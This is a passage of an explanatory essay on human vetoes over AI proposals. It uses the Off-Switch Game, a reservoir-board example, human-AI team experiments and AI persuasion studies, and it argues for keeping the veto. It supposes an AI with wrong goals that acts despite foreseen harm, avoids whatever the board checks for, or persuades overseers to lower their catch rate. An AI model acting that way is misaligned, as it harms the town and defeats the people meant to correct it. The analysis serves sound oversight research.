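*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question from the proposer's side. It describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't certain what that is. Let $U$ be the action's value to her, relative to doing nothing. A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, while acting at once is worth $E[U]$. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative.

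In the earlier microbe example, the microbe has an 80% chance of being harmless. Releasing it earns €12 million if it is harmless and loses €18 million if it is not. Releasing it at once is therefore worth €6 million on average, while first asking somebody who knows whether it is harmless is worth €9.6 million, a gain of €3.6 million.

Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot expects the action to be good on average, its gain from waiting works out as

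$$\Delta = h\,p\,L - f\,(1-p)\,G,$$

which is the same comparison that decides whether a veto is worth having. With the board's rates of 60% and 6%, asking about the microbe is worth €7.6 million, which still beats acting. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 20%, asking would be worth €10.9 million and acting €11.4 million. An AI that shared the town's goals and judged the risk correctly would then prefer not to ask.

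In this original game, the person knows everything the robot knows and also knows her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know things that the other doesn't. In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The AI knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, and the person knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

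| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. Legacy code is worth running on average, but a person who sees only the version number would block it on version 1.0, where it works. When the AI does ask, the person also learns that the code is modern.

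The result that matters most for the reservoir board concerns a person whose information is redundant. Write $S$ for the true state of the world, $O^A$ for what the AI observes and $O^H$ for what the human observes. The human's observation is redundant if

$$O^H \perp S \mid O^A,$$

which means that once you know what the AI has observed, the human's observation tells you nothing more about the world. Garber and colleagues prove that there is then an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never waits for approval. It can work out for itself anything that the human's decision would have contributed. Waiting may be equally good, for example if the human would approve everything the AI decided to propose, but it can't be better.

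The board's cues come close to meeting this condition. The AI wrote the covering letter, knows that the release is permanent, and may well have read the ecologist's advice. The board's information is not redundant if the ecologist writes to the board directly with something the AI hasn't considered, or if the fisherman mentions the leaking spillway. The board may also know better than the AI how much the townspeople care about the fish. In the original game, this kind of knowledge gives the robot a reason to wait.

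Giving the person more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant of the file example, the best AI always asks when the person sees only the leading digit of her version number, but asks about only one of the two types of code when she sees the whole number.

### Why the result doesn't justify removing the veto

Garber and colleagues assume that the AI and the human want exactly the same payoff, the human is rational, asking costs nothing, and both understand the game and play it once. They also point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so people may not want the policy that maximises it.

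The argument depends mostly on the assumption of shared payoffs. An AI that knows everything the board knows will use that knowledge for the town's benefit only if it wants what the town wants. If its training left it with a different goal, such as cheap pumping, it could foresee the damage to the river and release the microbe anyway. The AI would still learn nothing new from the board's cues, but only the board would act on them.

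The AI's assessment of itself can also be wrong. The theorem assumes an AI that draws the right conclusions from what it has observed, but a real one might give the ecologist's letter too little weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that is overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct. So the AI can't be the one to decide that the board's approval is unnecessary, because an AI with the wrong goals or too much confidence would reach the same conclusion.

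Even a small chance that the AI has the wrong goals greatly lowers the break-even ratio. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that half the AI's proposals are flawed if its goals are wrong, compared with one in 1,000 otherwise. The overall base rate is then about 0.6%, and the break-even ratio falls from 100 to about 17. More than four-fifths of the expected flaws come from the unlikely case, so most of the veto's value does too. But this calculation still uses a 60% catch rate, which is optimistic for an AI with the wrong goals, because it would have a reason to avoid whatever the board looks for.

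### What do people add to a stronger system?

Experiments on people working with better-performing systems mostly find that people make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the human and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.54 standard deviations where the AI alone outperformed the human, but where the human alone outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the human alone.

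Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Explanations and confidence scores did not significantly change how well people and AI did together.

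More recent studies have found similar results. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people using a lie-detection program would have been close to 89% accurate if they had always followed it, but they reversed too many of its judgments. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 where it was wrong, and the 5-point gain could easily be chance. So seeing the model's answers mainly led people to accept correct ones and did little to help them catch mistakes.

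These experiments mostly scored people on measures such as accuracy, which can make a worthwhile veto look like a loss. Most also asked people to choose an answer, not just refuse a doubtful one.

A well-known example of people resisting a faulty system comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff who decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. A technical fault caused the program to calculate some scores from wrong data, and the researchers later worked out what those scores should have been.

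Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones, so their likelihood ratio was at least 1.25. They did better with risks that the program had understated. When the program showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the understated ones they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

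Unlike the reservoir board, the staff had their own information and experience. They had heard the call, which the program had no access to, and could look up the family's correct records, so the fault left the program with less information than they had. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Because the study measures errors against the corrected score, it shows that staff could catch a breakdown in the program, but not that they could catch the mistakes it makes when it works properly. The risk of a breakdown is still a good reason to keep a person involved, since the program kept producing scores with no sign that its data were wrong.

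### What does the proposer's explanation do to the catch rate?

So far the AI has only sent in a file and waited for the vote, but it could also answer the board's questions, and AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test, an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

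The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a speaker was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

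An explanation helps the board only if it would have read differently for a flawed proposal. If the AI can make an equally good case for sound and flawed proposals, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1. If its explanations make every proposal look half a standard deviation less alarming, the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% and the false rejection rate from 6% to 2%. This amounts to a shift in the board's threshold, and a board that knew about the shift could undo it by being stricter.

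A stricter board can't repair the damage if some explanations are more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to soundness. If these differences in persuasiveness double the random variance in how alarming proposals look, the board's $d'$ falls from 1.8 to about 1.3. A board that still refused 6% of sound proposals would then catch only 39% of flawed ones.

Explanations can also mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But explanations that admitted doubt helped in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, so a proposer that knows its weak points and wants the board to see them could raise the catch rate.

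Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade online volunteers discussing British politics, so a board questioning a system without that instruction might be harder to sway. The effect also faded, from an average shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That would help a board only if it could put off its vote on the microbe for months after the conversation.
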